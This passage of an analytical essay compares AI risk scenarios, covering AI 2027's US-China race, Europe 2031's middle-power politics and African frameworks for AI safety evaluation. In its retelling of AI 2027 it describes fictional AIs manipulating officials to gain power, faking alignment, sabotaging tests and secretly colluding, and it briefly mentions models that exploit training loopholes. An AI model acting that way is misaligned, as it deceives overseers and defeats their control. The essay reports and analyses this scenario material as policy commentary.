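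The scenario's compute figures give this some support. When the President takes over the AGI projects of OpenBrain's five leading rivals, OpenBrain gains about 30% of the world's compute, an average of six percentage points per rival. A unified Chinese project with 10% would be bigger than the average American rival, though half the size of OpenBrain.

*AI 2027* replies that clever researchers can make up for a shortage of chips only while humans do the research. It accepts that DeepSeek did this with its V3 model. But in the scenario, AIs do all the AI research in both the US and China by the end of 2027, so more compute provides more and better researchers as well as more experiments. This is convincing if takeoff is as fast as in the scenario. If progress depends on human insight for a few more years, a fast follower has much better prospects.

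The reviewer's forecast also has a weak point. The reviewer expects China to be happy as a follower in 2026 and says only that nationalisation "could happen", but in the forecast China draws level in 2027 because it has nationalised. Both can be true only if Beijing changes course in late 2026 or early 2027, a few months later than the awakening the reviewer finds too sudden.

### Is China mainly a reason not to stop?

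Another criticism is that China is in *AI 2027* mainly to supply a threat. When somebody wants to slow down, what matters is how far China is behind the leader, and China's wishes hardly count. In September 2027, OpenBrain's leaders are interested in shelving Agent-4, but DeepCent is two months behind. In October, that two-month gap is a main argument against slowing down when the Oversight Committee meets. In the race ending, Agent-5 wins more freedom by promising victory over China, and in 2028 it persuades the American military to take humans out of the loop by describing terrifying Chinese weapons. In the slowdown ending, researchers beg for more time in April 2028 but are refused because DeepCent is close behind.

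The two endings also treat the countries' AIs differently. American AI is aligned in one ending and misaligned in the other, while Chinese AI is misaligned in both and betrays its own government in the slowdown ending. A reader could easily conclude that safety requires an American victory.

US Vice President JD Vance seems to have taken away something like this. He told the columnist Ross Douthat in 2025 that he had read the scenario. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too.

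Part of this criticism has a good answer. In the race ending, Agent-5 exaggerates the Chinese threat to manipulate Americans and gain power. China's AIs use the same tactic in Beijing, and everyone who believes them dies. The General Secretary asks for a treaty and an American refuses. DeepCent fails at alignment because it is in second place and can't slow down without falling further behind, as would be true of any developer in that position. Even Vance's reply treated a pause as a real option, which is more than most politicians had done in public.

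The scenario therefore seems better intended than the criticism suggests, but the criticism is right about how the plot works. After mid-2026 the Chinese leadership wants only to catch up or to make the Americans stop. Its hawks favour action against Taiwan, and its "doves" suggest breaking into an American data centre. Nobody in Beijing argues that China should put AI into its factories instead and let the Americans take the risks. Chinese workers who lose their jobs and provinces that want the chips for themselves have no influence either. China only narrowly reaches the fifth step of the scale because it has internal politics, but all the factions accept the race.

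### Is there a race to superintelligence?

The most basic objection is that the race may not exist. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that the United States and China are not really racing to superintelligence, and that talk of a race could start one. Even Aschenbrenner, in a passage of *Situational Awareness* that Amadori and colleagues quote, describes what could happen "if and when" the Chinese Communist Party mobilises for AGI, so in 2024 he didn't think it had.

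Some American institutions have nevertheless called for a race. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) cite this as a sign that the idea of a race was gaining influence, but find that the idea had not yet changed American military or industrial policy much. They distinguish a race to superintelligence from the older aim of keeping a general technological lead over China. A government can subsidise chip factories, restrict exports and promote AI in industry without racing to build superintelligence. Likewise, China's AI Plus is evidence of technological competition but not of a race to superintelligence.

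Katzke and Futerman also explain how a belief in a race can bring one about. They start from the two assumptions that racers make: superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and governments know this and care most about their own survival. They argue that if both are true, racing is extremely dangerous. A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has a strong reason to attack data centres before the project is finished. A system that could defeat a superpower's army could also destroy its makers if they lost control of it. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge could overpower their country's democratic institutions.

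Governments that understood these dangers would prefer that both sides hold back, and would race only if they expected the other side to race. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma. The table uses invented numbers to illustrate how good each outcome is for the United States. The numbers for China are the same with the roles reversed.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 4 | 0 |
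| United States races | 3 | 1 |

Suppose American officials think China will hold back with probability *p*. Holding back is then worth 4*p* to them, and racing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*, so holding back is better if *p* is above one half. If officials put the chance at 60%, they hold back. If speeches and scenarios lower their estimate to 40%, they race, even though China's plans have not changed. Chinese officials then see the United States racing and have good reason to race too.

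The result depends on valuing a lone win at 3. If winning alone were worth 5, racing would be better whatever China did, making this a prisoner's dilemma. Supporters of a race generally believe something like this, because they expect the winner to control its superintelligence and use it well. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the United States gets most of what it wants by staying ahead, but in the race ending, trying to stay ahead leads to everyone's death.

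Katzke and Futerman hope that governments could build trust through verification, partly because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI and have little connection with the rest of the economy. This seems optimistic, because OpenBrain, a commercial company, uses the same models to write software for customers and to speed up its own research. Inspectors could easily find its data centres, but they would have trouble telling which activity was going on inside.

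The main reply to Ó hÉigeartaigh is that the lack of a race today is weak evidence about 2028. He concedes part of this. Amadori and colleagues quote him as saying that AI may at some point become capable enough for a leader to keep its advantage indefinitely. If Chinese officials came to believe that this point was near, they could mobilise quickly, and American planners can't wait for proof. Companies can also race without their governments. But preparing for a Chinese mobilisation may help to cause it, and *AI 2027*, whose hawks are responding to a race that has already begun, gives this possibility little attention.

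### Chinese readers and Chinese scenarios

*Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* gives some idea of how the scenario was received in China. It examines nine items, mostly from 4 to 7 April 2025, the first days after the scenario's publication: one news article that appeared on two large platforms, a forum thread, two videos and five posts on blogs and similar sites.

Many of these Chinese accounts of *AI 2027* left China out. The news article, on Sina Finance and The Paper, printed a timeline of the scenario with no Chinese events. One video, a 46-minute extract from a three-hour interview with two of the scenario's authors, stopped before the part about the race with China. The fullest account of the Chinese plot was on a personal blog that thinly disguised the country as "East Big". Another post, labelled science fiction, recounted the theft and the threat to Taiwan,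 and had 24 views two weeks later. A blogger on Tencent News copied the heading about China waking up in mid-2026 and joked that the country was already awake.

Readers were franker on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, where a thread about the forecast had more than 36 replies and about 155,000 views. Many objected to the portrayal of China as an antagonist, and some suspected that the forecast was meant to influence American policy. One contributor took it seriously because of Kokotajlo's earlier predictions. Others criticised its support for keeping AGI closed and its treatment of chip controls, or thought geopolitical instability would disrupt the timeline.

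The study proposes that censorship could show how much Beijing cares about AGI. The scenario's website stayed accessible in China although the scenario describes the fall of the Communist Party. If the leadership came to see AGI as a matter of national security, it would probably block such sites and impose an official line. The idea is clever, but it is a weak test at present because hardly anyone was reading about the scenario outside Zhihu, so censors had little reason to act whatever the leadership thought about AGI. It is also unclear from the study whether writers, editors or officials made the cuts. Several of the nine items repeated the same wrong page count, which suggests that they copied from each other and weren't all independent reactions. The items provide some evidence of what Chinese writers felt safe to publish in one week of 2025, but very little about government policy.

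No scenario by researchers in China has attracted international attention comparable to *AI 2027*'s. Language barriers and censorship may explain this as much as a lack of interest does. A Chinese author would find it risky to describe a divided leadership or a coup. Chinese scientists have worked on the same dangers in other ways. At a 2024 meeting in Beijing that Amadori and colleagues cite, Chinese and Western scientists proposed red lines for AI development, including a ban on systems that substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction.

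The reactions to *AI 2027* hint at what a Chinese scenario might change. The blogger who wrote "East Big" thought *AI 2027* overlooked shortages of energy and data. A story by the Zhihu critics might begin with American chip controls as the first hostile act and present open-weight models as a safeguard against a monopoly. The United States would then be the threat that makes it hard to stop AI development.

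### The dialogue of September 2026

In *AI 2027*, the US and Chinese governments don't negotiate seriously until late 2027. The real governments began earlier. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, they announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

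The White House's name for the talks, the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", is misleading. Donald Trump uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", a term he dislikes, so the talks are about AI in general and not specifically about systems far beyond human ability. According to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, Trump and Xi agreed to use the new term. But the Chinese State Council's statement, which ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints beside the American one, has "AI" wherever the White House has "SI". The American text therefore does not show that Beijing now takes superintelligence seriously.

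The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi planned to take the dialogue further in Shenzhen, alongside the Asia-Pacific summit of 18 and 19 November. In a speech on 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in control of them. He also wanted to prevent misunderstandings, and warned against illusions about the differences between the countries.

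Competition continued alongside the talks. In September Trump had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep American leadership. The new American rule on chips in foreign data centres came two days before the Shenzhen summit. Neither government has offered to pause. Still, their behaviour doesn't match the scenario's picture of a desperate China and an America that won't talk, at least while the Chinese leadership has no reason to think it is about to lose.

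Exchanging testing methods would also not be enough for the two countries in a crisis like the one in *AI 2027*. In the slowdown ending, American diplomats at a summit in June 2028 warn that China's AI is only pretending to be aligned, and offer a set of tests. The Chinese government won't hand over the model's weights, so it has older Chinese models run the tests in its own data centres. The results show no problems, but the Americans suspect that the AI has sabotaged them, and the talks stall. The exchange that Bessent described would likewise leave each government to test its own models.

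## What changes when Europe and other middle powers make decisions of their own?

In *AI 2027*, European leaders protest but cannot make anyone listen. *Europe 2031* (2026), by Juijn, van Baarsen and colleagues, gives European leaders several chances to act, and much of the plot is about why they waste those chances. The race between the United States and China continues whatever Europe does. Europe's decisions mainly affect who can use the best AI systems, on what terms, and who controls the machines that make advanced chips.

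### A scenario written for Europeans

Europe 2031's *About* page (11 June 2026) lists seven authors, most of them Dutch or German. Daan Juijn is research director of the Arq Foundation, a Brussels think tank. Judith Dada is a partner in a venture capital fund and advises the German government, and Michiel Bakker teaches at MIT and does research at Google DeepMind. The seven took the format from *AI 2027*. They say they aren't making a prediction and want to "shake the continent into action". Juijn told The Parliament Magazine, in *Europe's doomsday AI scenario comes alive*, that for many readers "we said the quiet part out loud."

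The first part covers January 2025 to June 2026 and recounts real events through two fictional characters, a French official in the European Commission's trade department and a German founder in San Francisco. European officials take DeepSeek's cheap R1 model as proof that compute hardly matters. The Commission announces a €200 billion AI fund, most of it repackaged money and private investment it hopes to attract. In April 2026 Anthropic gives Mythos, a model that is exceptionally good at finding software flaws, to a small group of partners. Britain's AI Security Institute is among the testers, but no EU government is.

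The speculation begins in August 2026, with the invented companies Atlas leading in America, Helios in Europe and Zimo in China. The German chancellor returns from San Francisco convinced that Europe has misjudged AI, and the French president and the head of the Commission agree. Their technical advisers want to exempt data-centre builders and chip suppliers from almost all regulation. Their political advisers warn that voters dislike AI and that governments might not survive such deregulation.

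An apparent earlier draft of *Europe 2031* names these two courses "The Drift" and "The Fight". The draft's *About* page calls them "an exercise in disciplined imagination". The published version drops the names and follows only the political advisers' course. Both versions end with an epilogue set in 2034.

### How Europe runs out of choices

In September 2026 the leaders announce €2 billion for a public research institute, four more large data centres, and a law that would require critical public services to run on wholly European cloud and AI software by 2032. The law guarantees customers for Helios but gives nobody outside Europe a reason to need it. Juijn and colleagues build the rest of the story on this weakness.

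In June 2027 Zimo publishes an open-weight model as good at hacking as Mythos. Criminals use it to lock hospitals, universities and regional governments out of their computers, and the agencies that have bought only European software have the weakest defences. Washington and Beijing respond by restricting the publication of frontier models. The attacks slow down, but Europe loses the only kind of advanced AI it could run without anyone's permission.

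Helios manages to stay about 18 months behind Atlas until January 2028. It then falls further behind, because American companies use their own AI to speed up research and have far more chips to run it on. In the draft of *Europe 2031*, the European company is 13 months behind in January 2028 and 16 months behind in November, so it takes ten months to make the progress the American leader made in seven. By November, AI has raised the leader's speed of algorithmic research to 2.2 times that of humans working alone, compared with 1.2 times for the European company. These figures are consistent if the leader was already working at about 1.7 times human speed in the first half of 2027, which is plausible on the draft's assumptions.

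The decisive American measure, the Frontier Inference Services Rule, comes in April 2029, when demand for AI exceeds the available compute. It limits *inference*, the running of trained models for customers. Countries in Tier 1, such as Britain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands, can buy as much as they like. Countries in Tier 3, including China, Russia and Iran, get nothing by default. Most of Europe is in Tier 2, whose members may together use no more than 25% of any American provider's frontier inference. European customers alone already use nearly that much, so Europe's supply falls by roughly half once about 80 other countries get a fair share. American companies lose no money, because other customers are waiting.

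The Commission then spends four months on a case under the Anti-Coercion Instrument, an EU law that allows trade penalties against a government that applies economic pressure. It finds that most penalties would hurt Europe. Tariffs on American cloud services, for example, would raise the price of something European companies are short of. It instead proposes to suspend American AI companies' intellectual property rights and to block takeovers. The harshest option is to stop the Dutch company ASML from supplying and servicing chip factories in Arizona. ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the most advanced chips.

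The proposal fails to win a qualified majority of member states. The Netherlands, Ireland, Poland and the three Baltic states vote against it, and Italy abstains. But these seven countries have only about 28% of the EU's population, and a measure normally fails only if it lacks the support of countries with more than 35% of the population, or of at least 13 of the 27 governments. Other governments must therefore have voted against it or abstained too, and the story would be more convincing if readers learned which ones and why.

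By March 2031 ASML is the only thing Europe has that both superpowers want. The White House demands that the company join a Dutch-American holding company in which Washington has the controlling vote. It offers capital and annual payments to European citizens, perhaps €100 each at first. If Europe refuses, the whole EU drops to Tier 3. China threatens to restrict exports of rare earths and robots if the Dutch accept. At a meeting in Washington the German and Polish leaders want the American deal, the Spanish prime minister prefers China, and the French president wants to refuse both. The main story ends before they decide.

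The published version changed several details of the draft:

| Detail | Earlier draft | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| Lag of the leading European company, January 2028 | 13 months | About 18 months |
| Lag later on | 16 months (November 2028) | Almost two years (May 2029) |
| Share of frontier inference for Tier 2 | 15% | 25% |
| Number of Tier 2 countries | About 30 | About 100 |
| The Netherlands | Not listed in Tier 1 | Tier 1 |
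| American demand over ASML | Move its most sensitive production to the United States | Joint holding company with a controlling American vote |

The higher cap is no kinder to Europe, since more countries have to share it.

The EU reaches the top of the five-step scale because disagreements between its governments decide the vote on retaliation. This scenario includes far more of the EU's internal politics than the earlier *AI 2027*, and allows more time for them to play out. Superintelligence is still only a worry in 2031, whereas by then in *AI 2027* either nearly everyone is dead or there is a world government. Europe's larger role is therefore due partly to the slower takeoff and partly to the scenario's European authors.

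### The course that Europe doesn't take

Neither version shows the technical advisers' plan being carried out. In the draft of *Europe 2031*, "The Fight" is two short paragraphs in which the French and German leaders give a grim speech without slogans. The text then jumps to 2034, where the French official looks back on a Europe that drifted. The draft gives her view of what would have worked, but doesn't show any government trying it or any rival responding.

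She most regrets Europe's lack of data centres. She thinks Europe could have raised its share of the world's compute from 5% to 15% or even 20% in five years by creating special zones where permits took three months instead of two years. American companies would have built much of it, because opening earlier is worth billions to them. In return, the data centres would have been in Europe and under European law, and the US government would have hesitated to cut off a continent that could do the same to the US.

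Raising Europe's share of world compute from 5% to 15% in five years would be a huge undertaking. If world compute doubled every year, it would grow 32-fold in that time, and Europe would need about 96 times its present compute. It would have to attract around 15% of all the compute added over those years. The project's own compute forecast still puts Europe's share at 5% in 2031.

The summary of Europe 2031 also recommends that Europe form a coalition with other middle powers, protect its strengths in robotics, and follow Denmark in making dismissals easier while paying for retraining and income support. It says leaders should describe a future with AI that people might want, which Europe 2031 acknowledges it hasn't attempted.

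These policies would be politically difficult. Inviting American companies in looks like the opposite of sovereignty, and suspending rules for one industry would anger many of the people who fought for them. Voters would bear the burden now, while the benefits would be years away. The official isn't sure that leaders should have tried, since populist parties might have replaced them and undone everything, but a few minutes later she is furious that nobody did. Juijn and colleagues leave the contradiction unresolved, which seems fair, because without a second branch they have no way to settle it.

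*Europe 2031 is a bet not a forecast*, by the newsletter writer Frederike, argues that this plan depends on many assumptions. Frontier models must be extremely valuable, European models must stay too weak to rely on, and the two superpowers must close off open-weight models. American providers must then give guarantees in exchange for a place to build. If open-weight models remain available and only slightly behind the frontier, Europe can run them on its own machines and has less reason to make that deal.

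The plan also assumes that controlling a data centre means controlling what happens inside it. A European government could switch off an Atlas data centre in Normandy or seize its chips, but it couldn't make Atlas supply its next model. Compute on European soil is therefore mainly a means of retaliation, and it works only if American companies badly need those particular machines. They would during a severe chip shortage like the one in the scenario, so the plan makes more sense there than in a world with plenty of chips.

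Another objection is that Europe might relax its laws before making a deal and then have nothing left to trade. *Europe 2031 a response and call for open ended inquiry* argues that American companies and officials are already using the weakness of European technology to push for deregulation.

### How well the numbers hold up

The most detailed evidence on Europe's position comes from the preparedness study by Negele and colleagues, which RAND Europe first published in December 2025. It reviews about 300 sources, all in English, and reaches a similar conclusion, that Europe risks having to choose between deep dependence and marginalisation. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the study and the scenario share authors. Juijn was joint lead author of the study, Bakker was another of its authors, and the Dutch edition of the scenario that Juijn and colleagues issued in August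 2026 also lists Maximilian Negele as an author.

The study puts European models 6 to 12 months behind. The best model from the French company Mistral scored 75.3% on a test of broad knowledge and reasoning, compared with 85.1% for a DeepSeek model and 88% for one of Anthropic's. The Mistral model also cost more to use than the DeepSeek model. Europe produced three notable models in 2024, while the United States produced 40 and China 15.

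The draft's 13 months is close to the top of that range, but the published 18 months is harder to reconcile with it. In the scenario, Helios has "held its position" since the Strasbourg speech of September 2026, so the lag must have been about 18 months by then. For the lag to grow from 12 months in November 2025 to 18 the following September, European developers would have had to make only four months' worth of progress in ten. This is possible, but the study gives no reason to expect it.

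The figures for compute agree more closely. The scenario and the study by Negele and colleagues both put Europe at 5%, but the scenario puts the United States at 80%, compared with 75% in the study and 72% in Epoch AI's more recent figures. The study puts China at 14%.

Europe looks weakest on capital. Its start-ups attract 6% of the world's venture funding for AI. OpenAI's revenue was running at $10 billion a year by June 2025, while Mistral's was $30 million for the whole of 2024. The scenario's factual part contrasts OpenAI's $122 billion funding round in March 2026 with an €830 million round for Mistral. The study argues that a company even a short time behind loses most of its customers and then lacks the money to catch up. Money alone doesn't solve the problem in the scenario, where Helios raises billions and still falls behind.

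### What has happened since June 2026

Most of the scenario's important events happen in 2027 or later, and the authors say that exact dates don't matter. It therefore makes more sense to check the trends than to ask whether a particular summit took place.

Some of those trends have continued. Juijn and colleagues wrote that Anthropic was on course for $100 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and Reuters, citing a single source, reported that its annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. The United States has also begun to license advanced AI by country, sooner than in the story. But the rule, from November 2026, covers chips and doesn't ration allies' use of models. It is meant to stop China from getting round export controls.

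Other details match reality less well. The factual part puts the largest American AI supercomputer at 1,250 megawatts, but Epoch AI's ranking of September 2026 puts the largest operating data centre at about 946. The two may count power differently. In the scenario, the United States and China first agree in the summer of 2027, when they restrict open-weight models. They actually agreed on a dialogue in September 2026, while Chinese companies were still publishing many of their best models. Beijing's policy of spreading AI through the economy gives it a reason to let them continue. If it does, the scenario loses one of its main steps towards European dependence.

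European policy may also be more flexible than in the Europe 2031 scenario. The Science|Business article *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction* describes a proposal for four tiers of cloud and AI sovereignty, with stricter requirements for more sensitive public services. Under this proposal, a hospital might be able to keep an American security product that the scenario's law would take away.

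### Which other states have a lever?

A lever is useful to a country if using it would hurt the other side sooner or more than the country itself. ASML shows how hard this is to achieve. In the story, ASML makes about 85 EUV machines in 2028. Withholding new ones would slow the growth of American compute, but existing machines would keep printing chips, at least until they needed servicing. Washington, by contrast, can cut off Europe's access to a model in an afternoon. By 2031, the United States has enough machines and maintenance skill to do without ASML for longer than Europe can do without frontier AI.

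The Dutch government doesn't fully control ASML's exports. In the scenario, the United States wants ASML to stop selling and servicing the older machines that China uses to make less advanced chips. When the Dutch refuse in May 2028, the United States threatens to apply the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends American law to goods made abroad with American technology. ASML would face heavy penalties, so the Dutch government gives in.

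Taiwan has an even stronger position in chips but less freedom to use it. A pause in deliveries from TSMC would hurt American AI companies within months, but Taiwan relies on the United States to deter a Chinese attack. In *Europe 2031*, two navies confront each other around Taiwan, and its government does nothing. South Korea, a leading producer of the fast memory that AI chips need, and Japan, which supplies materials and equipment for chip factories, face the same problem. In the scenario, the Dutch ask both countries for help in 2028, just after senior American officials have visited their capitals, and both are "politely unavailable".

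The scenario gives the Gulf monarchies no role, which makes the European plan look better than it is. They have cheap energy and large state investment funds, and they can approve a data centre without years of planning disputes. If Europe offered American companies permits in three months, Abu Dhabi could offer them in one. Later in the scenario, France pays €15 billion for 17% of Helios in 2028, and China lends to Portugal, Greece and a Spanish region in 2030. A Gulf fund could plausibly have provided the money in any of these cases and asked for something in return, such as early access to Helios's models. Gulf data centres would still need American chips, so Washington would have some say over how many were built.

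India is missing from *Europe 2031* as well. Its usual advantages are a market of more than a billion people and many engineers. A large market gives a country leverage while AI companies are looking for customers, but in 2029 they have more than they can serve. Losing India would hurt them no more than losing half of Europe does. The government would also struggle to withhold engineers, who choose where to work. India might have more influence earlier, for example by adopting a Chinese open-weight model before 2027 and persuading other countries to do the same. The American rule would presumably put India in Tier 2, where any inference it gained would come out of Europe's share.

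Dependence on American military protection can stop countries from using their economic leverage at all. In *Plausible tomorrow 3*, a scenario from the Dutch international relations institute Clingendael, the EU gives up on digital autonomy. By 2029 the digital deficits of the EU, Canada and Japan have become trade deficits for their whole economies. Some politicians propose special taxes on AI and social media products, but the idea goes no further after Donald Trump threatens to take the United States out of NATO. As in *Europe 2031*, the middle powers share a problem but deal with the United States separately.

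Britain may have found a cheaper way to gain influence, through technical expertise. Negele and colleagues report that the country's AI Security Institute began with £100 million, hired leading researchers within three months and gained wide access to test American models. The EU's AI Office has stronger legal powers but started with €46 million, and it has no mandate for defence or national security. Expertise can't compel companies to cooperate, but they have been willing to give useful testers access. They can also stop cooperating, as in *AI 2027*, where OpenBrain stops telling the British about its best models.

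### Could a coalition change the race?

The summary of Europe 2031 proposes a small group made up of the Netherlands, Germany, France, Norway, Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea. Each has something that AI developers need, such as chip technology, energy or researchers. Together they could demand access to frontier models or insist on safer ones. They could also mediate between Washington and Beijing, which the summary suggests might prove their most important role. A group of eight would also avoid the EU's problem of finding a majority among 27 governments.

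The case for middle powers acting together is stronger than their record in the scenarios suggests. Each stage of the chip supply chain depends on the one before it, so in principle a single country can hold it up. The Dutch could make an effective threat without Japan or Korea, but they need allies to share the punishment. Washington would find it much harder to penalise eight allies than one, especially if it bought essential parts from several of them. *AI 2027* never tests this, because the governments at its October summits make demands without using any leverage. In *Europe 2031* the Dutch have leverage, but no other country joins them.

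Washington could prevent such a coalition by placing its members in different tiers. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Britain and Canada are all in Tier 1, with unrestricted access. Germany and France are in Tier 2, and Norway probably is too. The members with the most important chip technology would have to risk their own supply of AI to improve that of the others. Poland votes against retaliation for a similar reason, because it fears Russia more than it resents the American rule. A coalition would have to form before the United States assigned the tiers.

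Slowing the race would be harder than getting better terms. China already can't buy EUV machines, so withholding them from American suppliers would mostly reduce the American lead, and the US government would treat that as help for China. To slow both sides, the coalition would need to offer each something in return for limits it could verify, and do so while new chips still mattered. In a takeoff as fast as the one in *AI 2027*, the race could be over before a shortage of new machines had much effect.

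The best opportunity in the story is therefore probably the dispute of May 2028, three years before the final ultimatum. Washington wanted the Dutch to stop supplying China and was prepared to use political capital to achieve this. The Dutch got nothing in return, but with French, German, Japanese and Korean support they could have asked for guaranteed access to frontier models or the right to test them before release. However, even a successful bargain would have widened the American lead over China, and Chinese leaders in the story already fear that the United States could use such a lead to neutralise their nuclear deterrent.

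## What do AI risk scenarios look like from Africa?

No African country makes the chips or chipmaking machines that give Taiwan and the Netherlands some influence over AI. African researchers have mostly asked what advanced AI could do to their own societies. *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations* (Ireri, Abungu et al., 2026) gives the most detailed answer. It sets out a method for deciding which dangers deserve a scenario and a safety test, but does not tell a story about the future.

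Some critics complain that companies test AI systems for use in places with steady electricity and enough doctors, then release them in places with neither. Only 40% of health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa have reliable electricity. Yet in January 2026 the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced a $50 million programme to bring AI tools to 1,000 clinics in Rwanda and other African countries.

### How much harm counts as severe?

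Ireri and colleagues call harm critical if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people over months or hundreds within weeks, or if it costs a country 5% of its annual GDP. They based the casualty thresholds on recent disasters caused by people. Attacks in the Ethiopian town of Axum in November 2020 killed hundreds of civilians in about a day, and the crisis after Côte d'Ivoire's 2010 election killed at least 3,000 people in five months. They also cite Burundi's 2015 political crisis, which killed 700 to 1,000 people within a year. That death toll would not meet their thresholds unless most of the killing happened within a few weeks.

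The economic threshold differs more from current practice. OpenAI's safety framework and the 2023 version of Anthropic's both refer to hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A loss of $200 billion would be about 6% of Britain's annual output but more than 150% of Kenya's, and 20 times Kenya's foreign reserves. An AI disaster could therefore ruin Kenya's economy and still cause too little financial damage to meet the companies' definitions.

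A threshold of 5% of GDP is about $6.5 billion for Kenya and $40 million for São Tomé and Príncipe, Africa's smallest economy. California and New York use a $1 billion threshold in their AI laws. That is lower than 5% of GDP for any country with a GDP above $20 billion, including Kenya, so the percentage threshold mainly helps the smallest economies.

Ireri and colleagues scale financial losses, but not deaths, to the size of the country. This is defensible because a life counts the same everywhere, while a country's ability to absorb a financial loss depends on its wealth. But if the aim is to find disasters a country would struggle to recover from, a thousand deaths would matter far more in São Tomé than in Nigeria.

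### One risk worked through

In the model, risk combines a *hazard* (a source of danger), a *vulnerability* (a weakness that lets the danger do harm) and *exposure* (how much people and systems come into contact with the danger). Ireri and colleagues illustrate this with malaria. From 1955 the World Health Organization ran a global eradication campaign that used much the same spraying programme everywhere. It succeeded in many regions but failed in tropical Africa. The hazard was the same, but African health systems were weaker and more people lived where malaria was common.

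A danger must also pass two tests to count as a severe AI risk. It passes the *amplification* test if the harm would have stayed below the threshold without frontier AI. The *suddenness* test excludes harm that builds up slowly, such as 1,000 deaths over a decade. Ireri and colleagues would treat such harm as a social effect of AI that needs other methods.

They never apply the whole model to an AI risk in one place, but they discuss incitement to mass violence at several points. The table combines those passages.

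| Part of the model | Incitement to mass violence |
|---|---|
| Hazard | A politician or armed group uses a frontier model to produce messages aimed at local ethnic or political divisions |
| Vulnerability | Old grievances, security forces that people distrust, few fact-checkers |
| Exposure | Everyone the messages reach, including people offline who hear them on the radio or from neighbours |
| Amplification | Without the model, the campaign would have been too small or too slow to cause killing on this scale |
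| Suddenness | Violence spreads within days, before the authorities can respond |
| Outcome | Hundreds of deaths within weeks, which crosses the threshold |

One scenario might begin with a disputed vote count. Supporters of the losing candidate use AI to generate thousands of voice messages in six languages, each describing an invented massacre in a village the listener knows. Local radio presenters repeat the stories. Two days later, the electoral commission issues a denial in English in the capital.

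The amplification test is the hardest to pass. The killings in Axum and Côte d'Ivoire happened without frontier AI. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) reports that deepfakes and AI-generated hate speech worsened ethnic conflict during the Tigray War in Ethiopia. But the war ended in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it provides little evidence of what today's models could add.

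The test can also lead planners to prioritize the wrong country. Ireri and colleagues take it from liability law, where courts use it to decide whether a factor more likely than not caused a harm. Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI raises the chance of mass killing after an election from 1% to 3% in a peaceful country. If the killing happens, AI is probably the reason, since it accounts for two of the three percentage points. In a country close to civil war, AI might raise the chance from 20% to 30%. AI then accounts for only a third of the risk, so the case fails the test, even though AI has added ten percentage points instead of two. Ireri and colleagues set a high bar so that resources go where the risk is greatest, but in this example planners who applied it would send resources to the safer country.

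### Planning with little data and a weak state

Few African countries have good records or many AI specialists, so Ireri and colleagues adapt several standard methods to produce numbers like these.

Structured expert elicitation asks specialists for probabilities and gives more weight to those who did well on test questions with known answers. Ireri and colleagues would have AI experts, who may live abroad, estimate what future models will be able to do, and have African conflict analysts, health officials and biosecurity specialists estimate what would follow in their own countries. The election example needs both kinds of expertise. An engineer might judge when a model will be able to imitate a regional accent, while an analyst who knows the region judges how many groups would use it and how fast the violence would spread.

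Scenario planning suits organisations with little money because it doesn't need precise figures. Ireri and colleagues suggest starting with quick desk studies of similar past events and studying a risk in more depth only if it seems likely to cross the thresholds. Where few people are online, planners should hold workshops in person with the communities concerned and look for indirect effects. For example, a farmer who has never used a chatbot could lose a loan because a foreign bank's AI system rated the district too risky.

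Solutions are also less reliable in a weak state, so Ireri and colleagues would multiply the benefit of each one by the chance that the government carries it out. If a rapid-response team would halve the risk of election violence, but there is only a 30% chance that the ministry will set one up, planners should expect a 15% reduction in risk. Few scenarios about the United States or Europe make this adjustment, though the wasted opportunities in *Europe 2031* suggest that they should.

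Ireri and colleagues find no distinctively African way for misalignment to lead to disaster. A model that exploits loopholes in its training goal will do so in Lagos as well as in London. But African conditions might reveal a fault that tests elsewhere have missed. For example, a model might refuse dangerous requests in English but not in a language its developers never tested.

Ireri and colleagues acknowledge that the method is poor at finding new kinds of harm because it works back from known disasters. It would probably not have produced the ending of *AI 2027* in which two misaligned systems secretly make a deal. It is better at showing what an ordinary failure would do in a place where clinics have no electricity and police have no fuel.

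### The four worlds of the Institute for Security Studies

The most quantitative African scenarios come from the Institute for Security Studies, a think tank based in South Africa. *Africa in the World* (2022) describes how the institute's African Futures and Innovation programme built four scenarios that year and presented them at public events in August and September. The scenarios originally ran to 2043 and now run to 2050.

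The programme varied how closely countries remain connected through trade and cooperation, and how far they pursue sustainability and a fair distribution of wealth. It then adjusted International Futures, a computer model from the University of Denver, to fit each combination. The Institute for Security Studies' *Global Power Shifts* describes the results for the whole world.

In the Sustainable World, middle powers rebuild international cooperation and African countries move towards a common market. In the Growth World, the United States and China strike a grand bargain, trade flourishes, and governments neglect inequality and the climate. Nationalism and trade barriers shape the Divided World, which the Institute considers closest to the present. In World@War, rivalry between the United States and China leads to a series of wars, beginning in the Middle East.

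The following table compares the size of the African and world economies in 2050. The African figures come from the Institute for Security Studies' *Africa in the World*. The percentages show how much smaller each economy is than in the Sustainable World.

| World | African economy in 2050 | Shortfall | World economy in 2050 | Shortfall |
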